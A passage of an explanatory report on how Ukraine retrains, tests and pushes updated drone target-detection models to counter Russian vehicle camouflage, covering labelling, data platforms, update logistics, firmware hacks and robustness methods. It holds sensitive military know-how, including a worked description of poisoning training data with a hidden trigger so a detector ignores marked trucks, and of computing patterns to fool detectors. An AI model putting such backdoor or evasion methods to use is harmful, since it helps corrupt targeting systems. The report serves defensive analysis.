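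Because the software misses so many vehicles anyway, a new disguise is hard to notice at first. Suppose reviewers find ten striped trucks in their video and see that the software caught only four. At its usual detection rate of 70 percent, they would expect seven. But four or fewer happens by chance about once in 20 times, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. If the paint had cut the detection rate to 50 percent, reviewers checking ten trucks would see a count that low only 38 percent of the time. With fifty trucks, the same threshold for suspicion would reveal the drop about 90 percent of the time. So reviewers may need dozens of sightings, all found by eye, to be confident that a moderately effective disguise works.

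Attack drones provide less footage for retraining. A one-way drone destroys its camera and anything stored on board, so only the video it transmitted survives. Jamming interrupts that video when the drone is relying most on its software. If a drone loses its link, flies past a striped truck and crashes in a field, the operators know only that it didn't find a target. If a reconnaissance drone was filming the same road, its video could show what happened.

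The software can also steer reviewers away from its own mistakes. CSIS reports that algorithms rank live drone streams by how much is happening in them, with relatively empty fields lower on the list. This is a sensible way to save people's time, but if the ranking relies on a detector that misses striped trucks, a road full of them may be classed as empty, and nobody will watch the video that would have exposed the problem. As a precaution, people could watch a small random sample of the low-ranked streams, which would take little time.

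### Finding the right frames

Ukraine has labelled only a tiny part of its video. More than 9,000 of its drones are in the air collecting many terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts the archive at more than two million hours. The ministry's labelled data set has about 5 million frames, or one for every 24 minutes of an archive that size. At 30 frames a second, those frames would make 46 hours of continuous video.

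Labelling every frame would be wasteful, because the thirty frames in one second of video are nearly identical and a model learns little more from all thirty than from one. Whoever selects the frames looks for ones that show the same kind of truck at different distances, in different light and on different roads.

The footage also has to reach the people who select it. Developers told Euromaidan Press that data is hard to assemble because it often sits in separate databases and units. DELTA gives Ukraine a common place to store much of it. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, said that Russia is still trying to develop a comparable system and that its past reliance on Western servers has made it harder to store drone footage. If she is right, Russia may find it harder to keep its detectors current than to mass-produce the drones that carry them.

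A large archive helps little against a disguise that appeared last week. The first available pictures may come from the enemy's social media, as they did with the zebra-striped trucks. CSIS notes that Ukrainian firms build data sets from social media as well as from their own combat flights. But a truck in a soldier's roadside snapshot looks very different from the same truck seen by a drone 200 metres up.

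As a shortcut, Ukrainian engineers could stage the footage by painting a captured truck in the new pattern and filming it from a drone as it drives around a training ground. They could collect hundreds of frames in a day and would know exactly where the truck was in each one. But the model would learn from only one truck on one piece of ground, and Zvook's experience with staged recordings suggests that this can be a serious handicap.

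### Who draws the boxes

Avengers started as a group of volunteers in 2022, when Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian highways. According to CSIS, they collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, labelled the vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely past the cameras in most areas, and the models lost much of their value without any Russian deception. Because the fighting had moved, the team now had to work with drone video, which showed vehicles from new angles and in a wide range of sizes.

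The Avengers team moved into the ministry and concentrated on the infrastructure for training models. It did not have enough staff to label the data, so volunteers and private companies helped. But people label differently. One person might draw a box round a whole truck while another leaves out the half behind a bush, or one might write "truck" where another writes "armoured vehicle". Training on inconsistent labels gives a model contradictory corrections. The team therefore wrote labelling standards, which also cover other properties of the footage, including resolution, season and metadata (the record of when, where and with what equipment someone shot a frame). Footage labelled to these standards makes up what the team calls its "universal military data set". Because the labels are consistent, engineers can filter the data set, for example for winter footage from one type of camera.

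A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training the model, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. Rough arithmetic supports this for a large data set. At one minute a frame, labelling 5 million frames would keep about 40 people busy full-time for a year. Countering a single new disguise is a much smaller job. Labelling 3,000 frames would take 50 hours, or one working day for six or seven people. If someone has already found the frames, labelling probably won't delay an urgent update.

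Software can do part of the labelling. Avengers built models to assist its human labellers, and usually a model proposes boxes and a person corrects them. This saves the most work on familiar vehicles and the least on new disguises, for which the model proposes no box. If a tired labeller accepts a frame in which the model missed a striped truck, training will teach the next model to treat such trucks as background. Tracking software is safer for new disguises because a person draws the box once, and the tracker carries it through the following frames without needing to recognise what is inside.

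### Access for companies and allies

Private firms make many of the detectors on Ukraine's drones, so the ministry uses two platforms to bring the firms and its data together.

Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 and runs on software from the American company Palantir. It holds ordinary and thermal pictures of aerial targets, collected by soldiers, and Ukrainian developers who pass a security check can use it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom was initially meant to help interceptor drones find Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. More than 100 companies have since gained access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

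The Avengers collection includes ground vehicles, and companies access it through the Avengers Labs platform. In March 2026 the government adopted a resolution that opened training AI models on battlefield data to foreign partners as well as Ukrainian firms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) dates the announcement to 12 March. By late September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and three of the resulting products were in combat use, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

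Britain is the first foreign partner. The two governments signed an agreement on 24 August, announced in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to apply. They must also clear Ukrainian export controls. According to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, access is free, but companies must license to the Ukrainian army whatever they develop with the data.

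Under the ministry's terms for the March opening, companies train their models inside a protected environment and cannot download the data. These terms are tighter than the direct access to footage that Ritters describes. The download ban matters because encryption on the drone would be of limited use if dozens of firms held copies of the footage its model was trained on. According to CSIS, a drone maker can request footage that matches its own product, shot from a particular altitude or with a particular camera, and train on that selection.

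Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The ministry has not published the length of the delay. The delay hardly matters to a company building a general truck detector, but a company responding to a paint scheme that appeared last week has to add all of it to its update lag, unless it gets fresh footage from units that fly its drones. The platform therefore seems better suited to building good models than to fixing them quickly.

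### Retraining on a handful of trucks

CSIS reports that Avengers found small, specialised models much more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive one, so the team and its partners make separate models for different sources, such as satellite images or footage from a particular drone. But a new disguise may then require changes to every model that looks for trucks.

To update a model, engineers normally start from its current parameters, so that it keeps most of what it has learned, and train it further on a mixture of old and new frames. The right mixture is hard to find when there are few new frames. If 300 pictures of striped trucks are added to a set of 5 million, they make up 0.006 percent of it, and mistakes on them hardly affect the average error that training reduces. Engineers can use those 300 pictures more often in training, but if they overdo it, the model memorises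 those trucks on that road and fails to recognise striped trucks elsewhere, or it gets worse at recognising ordinary trucks.

Synthetic pictures are one way to get more variety. Engineers can take labelled pictures of green trucks and paint stripes on the trucks with software, or build a truck in a 3D program and render it from any angle in any pattern. Neither method requires labelling by hand, because the truck's position is already known. But computer-made stripes may have edges that are too crisp, or lack the mud and shadow of real ones, and the model can learn to rely on those differences. Engineers can only check for this by testing the model on real striped trucks, so they still need some footage from the front. Peter Kant's American labelling company, Enabled Intelligence, has released more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage for training AI. He told DefenseScoop,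 as quoted by Kyiv Post, that the footage stands out because it is "real – not simulated".

### Measuring the new model

A model can score well on the pictures it trained on by memorising them. Avengers therefore keeps a validation set, labelled examples that engineers never use for training. CSIS reports that if a model is meant to detect a certain Russian tank, the set includes that tank in other colours, camouflaged, hidden in a bush and under an anti-drone net. These pictures show how often the model misses a disguised tank. To measure how often it raises a false alarm, engineers also need many pictures without a tank, including pictures of the tractors and civilian trucks it is most likely to mistake for one.

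Engineers have to put all the frames of a video in either the training set or the validation set. If they split consecutive frames between the two, the model is effectively tested on images it was trained on. Keeping each video whole is a problem when examples are scarce. Suppose the 300 frames of striped trucks show only twelve different trucks. Holding back four for validation leaves eight for training, and four are far too few to distinguish a model that detects 70 percent of such trucks from one that detects 50 percent.

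Figures quoted without such details are hard to interpret. Fakti.bg reports that the head of a company that built a combat model on Avengers Labs claimed a rate of false signals below 5 percent during training. That is a good result if he meant that fewer than one in 20 of the model's alarms were false. But if he meant that the model raised a false alarm on just under 5 percent of empty frames, it could produce more than one every second at 30 frames a second. A rate measured during training is also unreliable unless it comes from data that the model had not trained on.

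### Zvook and a week of listening

Zvook, a network of acoustic stations that detect low-flying drones, missiles and aircraft, has the most completely documented update loop in the war. According to CSIS, each station costs about $500 and consists of a microphone, a curved mirror that concentrates the sound, and a shoebox-sized computer. In early 2025 the stations covered about 20,000 square kilometres. They could detect drones up to 4.8 kilometres away, and a detection typically appeared in DELTA within 12 seconds.

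Sound recognition works much like image recognition. Software turns each recording into a spectrogram, an image with time along one side and pitch along the other, where brighter spots represent louder sounds. A propeller appears as a stack of bright lines. A neural network first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then works out whether the sound comes from a helicopter, a cruise missile or a drone with a petrol engine.

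When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train a model on it. It then upgrades the stations' software remotely so that they can all recognise the new drone. The update lag as defined here must be longer than a week, because that figure covers only the collecting and seems to start when the team knows that there is a new drone. CSIS gives no times for training, testing or the upgrade itself. A week is still impressive, and probably a good deal faster than the same team could manage against disguised trucks.

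Recordings of a new drone are much easier to get than footage of a truck, because a camera drone has to fly out to find the truck and may be lost. The microphones stay in place and survive. Once Russia fields the new drone in numbers, it flies past them night after night, and they record it whether or not the model recognises it. Radar and people on the ground can confirm what flew over, and a wreck often identifies it conclusively, so the team can go back and label recordings that the model got wrong.

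The enemy also doesn't usually try to disguise the sound of its drones. The noise comes from the engine and propeller, so changing it means changing the aircraft, and hundreds of drones of one type sound much the same until the factory changes how it builds them. Camouflage can vary from one truck to the next, because each crew can paint its own. After a week of collecting, Zvook has many recordings of the same sound, while engineers working on camouflage may have only one example of each pattern. This would change if Russia began disguising the sound, for instance with loudspeakers that imitate something else.

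Zvook's own engineers mention that possibility. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, also argue that gathering vast data sets for every new drone and season is impractical, and that developers should build adaptability into military systems from the start. Their experiment shows how hard it is to train a detector on a few staged examples. They wanted to detect small quadcopters at the front with portable microphones about a metre above the ground. Of some 68,000 clips in their main training set, only 441 were of small drones, each nine seconds long, for a total of 1.1 hours. Most of the rest came from microphones on towers, which had recorded larger aircraft and a lot of background noise. The team made the training recordings in field tests away from combat, and ran the final test on recordings from active combat zones in another season.

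The models were scored on F1, which combines recall (the share of drone clips that the model finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model needs both to be high to score well. The baseline scored 55.4 percent, and the improved approach scored 78.6 percent. If the improved model's precision and recall were both 78.6 percent, it would miss about one drone clip in five, and about one in five of its alarms would be false.

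Several changes produced the gain. The engineers processed the sound to reduce steady background noise, and let the model give more weight to the moments in a clip when a drone was audible. Training on the towers' recordings of larger aircraft also helped the model recognise small drones at the front. Pictures of other vehicles in other kinds of camouflage might similarly help an engineer who has few pictures of striped trucks, although the experiment does not test that.

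The recordings also show why a retrained model may not last even if the enemy changes nothing. Small drones sounded much the same in winter and spring, but the background noise at the front was clearly different. People often could not reliably tell the types of small drone apart by ear, so Vilhurin and colleagues labelled them all as one class.

### Planting false lessons

A force that retrains on whatever it sees at the front lets the enemy supply some of the training data. The enemy can then poison the data by planting misleading examples that corrupt the model. The crudest kind of poisoning makes the model worse in general, and a validation set will probably reveal it. A more dangerous kind leaves the model working normally except when a particular sign appears. Suppose someone adds fifty pictures of trucks with a red square on the roof and no box drawn round the truck to label it. No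 other picture contains a red square, so the model learns that a red square means there is no truck. The validation set has no red squares either, so the new model does as well on it as the old one did, but it then misses every truck with a red square.

Russia could try to corrupt the training data by posting doctored pictures where Ukrainian firms collect them, or by getting someone onto a labelling team. A fast update loop is more exposed than a slow one because fifty planted pictures make up a sixth of a batch of 300, and engineers who want the model out by morning have little time to look at each one.

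The usual defence is to record each picture's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since. A drone or ground station can digitally sign its video, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Engineers can then accept frames from known units, set aside pictures from social media until someone has checked them, and have two people label the same frames independently. If a model behaves strangely, they can look up which batch of training data caused it and retrain without it. Avengers Labs also screens the companies it admits. Their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the companies must not operate in occupied territory.

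Checking provenance and labels doesn't help when the footage is genuine but shows a staged scene. Russian crews could drive striped trucks until Ukraine's models learn to associate stripes with military vehicles, then paint stripes on plywood decoys. Every frame of the trucks would have perfect provenance and a correct label. The best protection is probably to train the models on striped things that are not trucks as well, but engineers have to think of that before the decoys appear.

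### How the US Navy shortened its cycle

The US Navy has published how long it took to retrain a visual and sonar detector before and after an effort to speed up retraining. Ukraine has not published comparable figures. The Navy's underwater drones use target recognition software to look for mines. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, started Project AMMO because the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict. ExecutiveBiz reports that five companies built tools to track, modify and redeploy the models. One of them, Domino Data Lab, supplies the software that connects the others' work.

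| Step | Before | After | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks | Domino Data Lab, earlier account |
| Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days | Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) |
| Putting a model on the vehicles | 6 months | 2 weeks | Domino Data Lab, earlier account |
| Putting a model on the vehicles | 6 months | 6 days | Domino Data Lab, 2026 |
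| Putting a model on the vehicles | 6 months | Less than a week | A Navy official, in gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* |

Most of these figures come from Domino, which has a great deal to gain from them. In April 2026 the Navy awarded it a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work. A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment when Stone (2026) reported on the contract in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*. But the official quoted by gCaptain gives much the same deployment time, and the explanation for the improvement is plausible. Updates used to wait for the vehicles' hardware maintenance, whereas the Navy now sends a new model by remote link when a vehicle surfaces. Much of the improvement in deployment time therefore came from removing a long wait, so a Ukrainian drone maker that never had such a wait cannot expect the same gain.

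Domino's software also monitors how well the models perform in the field and identifies failures, a step that Ukraine's engineers find very hard with trucks. This is easier under water, because a mine does not change its appearance in response to last week's model. Domino gives the example of moving from the Baltic, where the vehicles can recognise Russian mines, to the Strait of Hormuz, where they would need to recognise Iranian ones. Its chief operating officer says that the Navy could be ready in a week instead of a year. As with Zvook's new drones, the change is a new set of objects, and the Navy can anticipate it. A mine-hunting vehicle also normally comes back with its images, so if the model mistook a mine for a fish trap, a sailor can still find the error.

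## Getting the new model onto the drones

The Navy's mine-hunting vehicles can receive a new model when they return to the surface. Most Ukrainian attack drones fly only once, so somebody has to load the new model before launch. Until then the drones lie in boxes without power, and some are still on the way from a factory abroad.

### From a trained model to a file for the drone

Engineers train a detector on powerful computers, but it may have to run on a module that costs $50. They usually shrink it by quantisation, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Going from the 32 bits commonly used in training to 8 bits limits each parameter to 256 values and shrinks a 40-megabyte model to 10 megabytes. Engineers may also delete parameters that contribute little. They then convert the model to a format that the drone's chip can run.

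Shrinking a model changes its scores slightly. Suppose the full model gives a striped truck 0.53 and the smaller version gives it 0.48. If the threshold is 0.5, the box around the truck disappears again. This probably affects new disguises most, because a model that has seen few examples of something tends to score it close to the threshold. So engineers need to repeat the validation on the smaller model, ideally on the drone's chip, where they can also check whether the model keeps up with the camera.

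They may have to do this for many kinds of drone. Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024, according to CSIS. The Vector reconnaissance drone carries an Nvidia computer, while small attack drones have much weaker chips, and many still use low-resolution analogue video. A detector that works on sharp digital images can fail on this blurrier video.

One of the kits in the CSIS study, ZIR, consists of a camera and a computer about the size of a bar of soap, with a trained detector already installed. Fitting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustments. Updating a drone that already carries the kit should take much less time, since its wiring, weight and camera position don't change. But every new airframe needs its own fitting, and Ukraine introduces them constantly. Widely used modules make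 this easier. The Fourth Law has integrated its module into drones from dozens of makers, so its engineers can prepare one file and then check it with the different cameras and airframes.

An update can also make a drone fly worse. In ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026), a marine with the call sign Manuti, who installs firmware (the software built into a device) in a brigade workshop, explains that each drone has its own settings for flight stability and no longer handles well if someone installs different firmware. Replacing only the detector on a separate module avoids this problem.

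### By cable and over the air

An over-the-air update requires the drone to be switched on and have a data link to a server or ground station. Auterion, based in Virginia and Munich, makes Skynode S, a small computer that guides strike drones onto their targets. Auterion's *Software Update* lists three ways to update its Skynode computers: remotely from a web-based fleet tool, through the app on the ground station, or from a laptop over a USB-C cable. If the app is connected to the drone by radio, it prompts the user to connect a cable. The drone's computer then reboots, checks the file and installs it, which can take up to 5 minutes. The file contains both the operating system and the flight-control firmware, so a careful unit would update a few drones and fly them before updating the rest.

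The fleet tool can update a drone remotely only over the mobile phone network or another network link. Connecting a Skynode S to the phone network requires an adapter that Auterion doesn't supply, according to its *Add LTE to Skynode S*. A strike drone with an ordinary radio link therefore gets its update by cable. Auterion also makes a separate AI computer, which is updated by micro-USB or through a paired Skynode, so a drone carrying both has two sets of software to keep current.

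Other makers have published less. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module enables over-the-air updates, according to a company text in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, but the text does not explain how they reach a drone at the front. A reply on the French maker Parrot's developer forum, in *Simplification of offline update of firmware*, explains how to load update files directly onto its ANAFI UKR drone and controller without an internet connection. Zvook's remote upgrade is the clearest Ukrainian case of over-the-air updating, but it updates microphones that stay in one place with the power on.

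Updating by cable is workable even for large numbers of drones. At 5 minutes a drone, a workshop with ten cables could update 1,000 drones in a little over eight hours, plus the time to unpack them. Many units already have such a workshop. In Manuti's workshop, soldiers check the components and firmware of every new drone and test it before a mission, so loading a new AI model would add one step to their existing checks. He thinks the biggest problem is the number of different drone models and configurations, and updates would add to it if each maker had its own files, accounts and tools. A Ukrainian officer quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW* wants every unit to have a laboratory that can reconfigure its drones.

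### Old drones in the warehouse

Drone radios already go out of date before anyone flies the drones. Lyutyy told LB.ua (2025) that his unit might fly a hundred drones out of ten thousand successfully before the enemy found a countermeasure, leaving the rest in the warehouse. His unit then buys new radio parts, sometimes with its own money, because a 4,000-hryvnia part can save a drone worth 20,000 to 25,000. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that the state buys drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000, and that a radio frequency now stays useful for three months at most.

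The activist Serhii Sternenko claimed in September 2025 that more than half of the 2 million small attack drones the government had supplied were sitting in warehouses, unfit for use. He partly blamed delivery delays of one to six months, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* (2025). Sternenko is campaigning against the way the General Staff buys drones, and his foundation created a workshop that refits them, so there is reason for some caution about his figure. But the other accounts also report that large stocks go out of date.

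Detectors are easier to update than radios because the work requires no soldering. The foundation's workshop refits up to 2,000 drones a month, so a batch of 20,000 would take at least ten months. Loading a new model onto the same batch with ten cables would take about three weeks of eight-hour days, provided the chip could run it.

Someone also has to locate the drones before they can be updated. Auterion and the Ukrainian maker Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike attack drones with Skynode S in July 2026. Janes (2026) reports that the companies combine the drones and Skynode S in Germany, so some drones will always be in transit during the months of delivery. Auterion (2026) promises that a future software update will let Shrikes fly as swarms without new hardware, but crews will probably have used up many of the early ones by then. Makers often don't know what remains in stock. TAF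 Drones offered free upgrades for its old Kolibri drones, some of which military units had left unused at their bases, but noted that it does not manage the army's warehouses.

### How quickly a fleet changes

Suppose a unit keeps 1,000 drones and receives as many each day as it uses. Crews take drones from the stock at random, so the share of the stock with the new model is also, on average, the share they fly with it. Let *p* be the share that can receive the update remotely, either at once or on arrival. The others keep the model they came with. Deliveries carry the old model for the first *d* days, because those drones were already packed, and the new one after that. If the unit uses *u* drones a day, the share with the new model is *p* until day *d*. On any later day *t* it is

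1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *u* ÷ 1,000)^(*t* − *d*).

The inputs in this table are invented, since neither army seems to have published real ones.

| Drones used per day | Days until deliveries carry the new model | Share reached remotely | Updated by day 7 | Updated by day 30 | Updated by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 100 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| 20 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 66% |
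| 100 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 20 | 30 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

A unit that flies a tenth of its drones every day soon gets rid of the old model without updating any of them, but only once deliveries carry the new one. With the delays Sternenko describes, that could take one to six months. An army that wants an answer to new paint within days has to update the drones it already holds. A unit with a good workshop could load the model onto its whole stock by cable in a day or two, which would do as much as a remote link to every drone.

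Someone also needs to record which version each drone carries. Auterion lets fleet managers group and update registered vehicles from a list, but a drone in a sealed box can't report its version. If half the stock has the new model and several drones miss striped trucks, engineers without that record may blame the new model for the old one's failures.

### The attack on the 1001 servers

In July 2025 hackers disrupted the distribution of "1001", Russian firmware that adapts drones from the Chinese company DJI for military use. The firmware removes DJI's flight limits and makes the drones harder to mislead with false GPS signals. Although 1001 is not a target detector, an army could distribute one in the same way.

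The developers, a volunteer group, distribute the firmware through service centres rather than by public download. They supply the centres with laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from a remote server and install them on the drones. The Russian cybersecurity expert Oleg Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the network had more than 400 centres by August 2024. He thinks the group distributes the firmware this way to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians.

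The developers confirmed that intruders had breached their servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They told operators to disconnect the terminals as a precaution, but claimed that nobody had tampered with the firmware. At first they called the risk of malicious code "extremely low". Shakirov reports that they later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. No outsider seems to have confirmed this. Nobody had claimed responsibility for the attack when Shakirov wrote, though he thought a Ukrainian intelligence agency was a reasonable guess.

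The damage is equally hard to establish. The developers claimed that about 200,000 drones had received the firmware by March 2025, but Shakirov notes that some experts consider the developers' totals unverifiable. Using those totals, he estimates that a pause would delay 500 to 560 drones a day. A three-day pause would delay roughly 1,600 drones, which units could still modify later or with other firmware. The Record later described the systems as "briefly" disabled, so the military effect may have been small.

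A similar attack in February 2024 hit COS Project, another Russian volunteer group, and its users could not update their drone controllers while it lasted. Kyiv Post reported that Ukraine's military intelligence, apparently describing the same attack, claimed that the "friend or foe" identification servers had failed and the Russian military had lost access to its drones. Shakirov's description suggests a more modest interruption, in which the attackers apparently overloaded the servers with traffic.

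Installing updates in a workshop did not protect the 1001 network, because every terminal depended on the same servers. Flaws in the drones can also block updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251*, a security advisory, describes a flaw in many DJI models that could stop later firmware updates, even though a firmware update is the only fix.

### Signatures, version numbers and rollback

An intruder could do more harm by replacing the detector than by switching the servers off. If they planted a model that fails to detect trucks with a red square on the roof, the update system would deliver it to the whole fleet.

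Digital signatures make it much harder for an intruder on the update server to send drones a forged file. The maker keeps a secret key on a computer with no network connection and uses it to compute a signature for each new file. Each drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. Before installing a file, the drone checks the signature and rejects the file if anyone has altered it since signing. An intruder could still withhold updates, but he would need the secret key to forge one.

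An attacker could still send out an old file with a valid signature, perhaps a model that the enemy has learned to fool. To prevent this, the maker puts a version number inside the signed file and sets the drone to install only files with a higher number than its current one. If a new model turns out to be worse, the maker can return to the old one by signing it again under a higher number. A drone with enough memory can also keep the previous model and restart with it if the new one fails to load. None of these measures stops the maker from signing a bad model by mistake, so testing and staged release still matter.

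Strict signing also conflicts with the way Ukrainian units work. In *Speed and Risk*, Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) describe MILELRS and MILBETA, Ukrainian firmware for radio receivers and flight controllers, designed to run on ordinary civilian parts and to let soldiers experiment. Schwennesen and colleagues credit it with defeating Russian jamming of the control link in spring 2024. But they warn that people sometimes change systems in the field immediately before use, so the drone no longer matches what anyone reviewed. Drones that accepted only the maker's files would be safer from tampering, but soldiers could no longer fix them at the front. A reasonable compromise would be to require signatures for the detector and let units adjust the radio.

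### What the enemy learns from a captured drone

Attack drones regularly come down in enemy territory without exploding, and some carry a readable copy of their software. Schwennesen and colleagues report that the Russians recovered the MILELRS and MILBETA firmware and put great effort into understanding it and using it themselves. They would learn even more from a detector, since its parameters are what they need to compute a deceptive pattern.

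According to CSIS, an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes much longer. But the chip has to decrypt the model to run it, so the key or the decrypted model is somewhere in the drone while it is working. Expensive chips can protect the key well, but a $50 module may not. If every drone uses the same key, a laboratory that extracts it once can read the model on all of them, so giving each drone its own key is safer.

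A PIN can stop the enemy from using a captured module, though it may not hide what is stored on it. VGI-9, a widely used targeting system that CSIS describes, requires a PIN before each mission. A similar PIN on a detector would make it harder to test which paint patterns fool it. Otherwise, Russian engineers could point a captured drone's camera at trucks painted in different patterns and see which ones it failed to recognise, even without reading the model's parameters.

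Frequent updates shorten the time that an enemy can use what it learns from a captured model. Suppose Ukraine replaces its model every 14 days, and Russia needs 10 days to extract the model from a captured drone, compute a pattern to fool it and paint the pattern on its trucks. Even if Russia captures a drone on the day a version comes out, the pattern has at most four days to work before Ukraine replaces that version.

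In practice, the pattern would probably keep working for longer. A model retrained from the old one's parameters may share many of its weaknesses, so the same pattern may still fool it. Training a very different model would help more, but it takes longer and needs more testing. The calculation also assumes that every drone gets the new model on the same day. In the first row of the table, more than half the stock still carries the old model after 60 days, and the pattern would keep working against those drones.

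## What robustness built in before fielding can do

Much of the drone stock may still carry the old model weeks after engineers finish a new one. How well those drones handle a new disguise depends on how well the engineers prepared the old model for things that were not in its training data.

A model made robust before fielding needs no data link, footage of the disguise or workshop to counter a new disguise, and hackers cannot delay its defence by shutting down an update server. It can also handle many related disguises at once. If a detector no longer relies on the colour of a truck, Russian crews gain little by switching from stripes to swirls, and Ukrainian engineers need not respond to each new pattern.

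### Training on varied paint

The simplest preparation is to train on more varied pictures. Engineers can use software to repaint the trucks in labelled pictures in thousands of random colours and patterns, cover parts of them, and add mud, fog or snow. Colour then no longer helps the model predict the label, so training favours features that survive repainting, such as the wheels and cab proportions. The engineers don't have to guess which pattern the enemy will choose.

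Experiments with cars suggest that patterns not computed to fool a detector are a manageable problem. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a detector trained on public overhead pictures of cars by pasting panels of random pixels onto car roofs in footage of a different street. The detector's mean average precision, which is high only if it finds most objects and scores them above false alarms, fell from 56 percent to 20. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested the same type of detector on drone footage of a car park. Random panels lowered its average confidence in the cars from 0.78 to 0.66. After further training on pictures of that car park, none of them containing a panel, the drop was only from 0.94 to 0.93.

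Much of the harm from crude paint seems to come from a detector's unfamiliarity with the place and the camera. Broad stripes stay visible at distances where random pixels blur into grey, so a striped truck may be harder to recognise than a car with a panel of random pixels. Still, an army that trains its detectors on varied, local data may already have much of the protection it needs against such paint.

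This robustness has the drawback De Cubber described with school buses. Civilians also drive KamAZ and Ural trucks, and a detector that ignores green paint and painted Zs will flag those too.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Random patterns are poor preparation for one that somebody has computed to mislead the model. Adversarial training computes such patterns during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Engineers look for the parameters θ that solve

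min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct labels, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and δ a change to the picture, such as a pattern on a roof. Δ is the set of changes the engineers allow, *L* measures the model's error, and *E* is the average over the training pictures. The inner part finds the allowed change that causes the largest error. The outer part chooses the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case error. In practice, training software alternates between the two parts. It computes a harmful pattern for the current model, adjusts the parameters on pictures containing that pattern, and then computes a new pattern.

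If each search for a pattern takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. An army can probably manage that, because training happens on servers and adds no computation on the drone. The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is more serious. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Depending on the benchmark, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they lost 8.5 points and still labelled only 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack.

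Those models label whole pictures, and the attacks changed every pixel slightly, so the figures don't transfer directly to a truck detector. But results for detectors are similar. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews several adversarial training schemes for them, all of which reduced accuracy. A redesigned detector called RobustDet did better, but its mean average precision was still at least 20 points lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones. *IPG* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid the loss by keeping half the training pictures free of patterns, but accuracy on clean pictures still fell somewhat. When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on a few hundred aerial pictures, it was unstable and gave bad results in every test.

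An army would bear this loss on every flight, including the many on which nobody is trying to deceive the drone. The protection also covers only the changes that engineers include in Δ. If Δ contains only roof panels, the formula offers no assurance about a truck painted all over. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a paper on software for spotting faked media, warns that training against a single type of attack can leave a model less resistant to other types.

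### Certified defences and pattern removal

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the result. One way to get such a proof is to cover different parts of a picture in turn and run the detector on each partly covered copy. If the pattern is small enough, at least one cover hides it completely, and the detector can find the truck in that copy.

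The proof holds only for patterns up to a certain size and number. It does not hold for stripes over a whole truck, because a cover large enough to hide the stripes also hides the truck. Wang and colleagues note that the certified detector ObjectSeeker fails against several patches or a large one. They also consider randomised smoothing, which combines the model's answers on many noisy copies of a picture, impractical for detection because it needs thousands of runs per frame. At 30 frames a second, even a thousand runs per frame would require a $50 module to perform 30,000 runs a second.

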